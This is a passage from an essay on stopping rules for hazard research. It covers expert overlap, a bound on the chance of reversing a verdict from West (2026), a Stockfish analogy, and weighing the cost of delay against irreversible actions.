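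Suppose the organisers had recruited experts with very similar training, and only six of the 120 mentions were unique. The same calculation gives 0.4%, which makes another month worth $2 million, so under the rule the team should stop. But the estimate is lower because the experts share blind spots, so the rule tends to end the search early for the teams that most need to continue. The figure of one in fifty is even less reliable, because estimating it requires knowing how important the undiscovered hazards are.

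A team that looks only one month ahead can also end a search too soon. Some discoveries require two facts that are each useless alone, as when Molina and Rowland combined the persistence of CFCs with what happens to them in the stratosphere. If the team finds only one such fact in a month, its recommendation won't change. The team should therefore also compare the gain from a longer search, such as six months, with its total cost.

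West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, offers a different rule, which is to stop when further thought is unlikely to reverse the verdict. Let *v* be the amount by which one action currently looks better than another, and *R* the expected total of the squared changes that further thought would make to *v*. If people can't predict the direction of their own future changes of mind, a standard inequality gives

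chance of reversal ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*)

With *v* = 10 and *R* = 25, the chance is at most 20%. With *R* = 4 it is below 4%.

West compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which searches for longer if its best move has changed recently. In West's example, the program switches moves on the 16th round of its search, switches back on the 18th, and stops after the 20th because its choice has stayed the same for three rounds. One reader objected that such rules of thumb work in chess because programmers have tuned them on huge numbers of games. West agreed that the estimate of *R* deserves some scepticism, although the inequality holds for any distribution.

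To estimate *R*, West assumes that people tend to think first of the considerations they judge most important. Suppose a team's last four discoveries changed its estimate by 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the changes keep halving, the remaining ones will be 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their squares add up to about 0.33. With *v* = 10, the chance of a reversal seems to be at most about 1 in 300. Then an immunologist joins and points out something that lowers the estimate by 15. The inequality was correct, but the team had based its estimate of *R* on the kinds of considerations it could already think of. West says the model concerns conclusions people could have reached from facts they already had, and doesn't guarantee that those facts are any good.

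West's rule also ignores the stakes. A 1% chance of reversal may be acceptable for a choice between two research projects, but not for the release of an organism that nobody could recall. But a team that includes the stakes by counting billions of lives under *G* could justify searching forever, so it has to count lives under *c* as well. If a measure would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points a year, each month's delay loses about 67,000 lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.0001 / 12).

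The team can often avoid this cost by acting before it stops searching. If it starts with a measure whose effects are easy to undo, people get the protection at once, and *c* falls to little more than the researchers' salaries. Irreversible actions call for a longer search beforehand, unless waiting is itself dangerous.

A team that can't confidently estimate *q* can still publish the value at which it would change its mind, 0.8% a month in the example, and let readers judge whether the real chance is lower. Before stopping, it should spend a month's budget on people from a field it hasn't consulted, since their answers will test its estimate of *q* better than another month with the usual panel.
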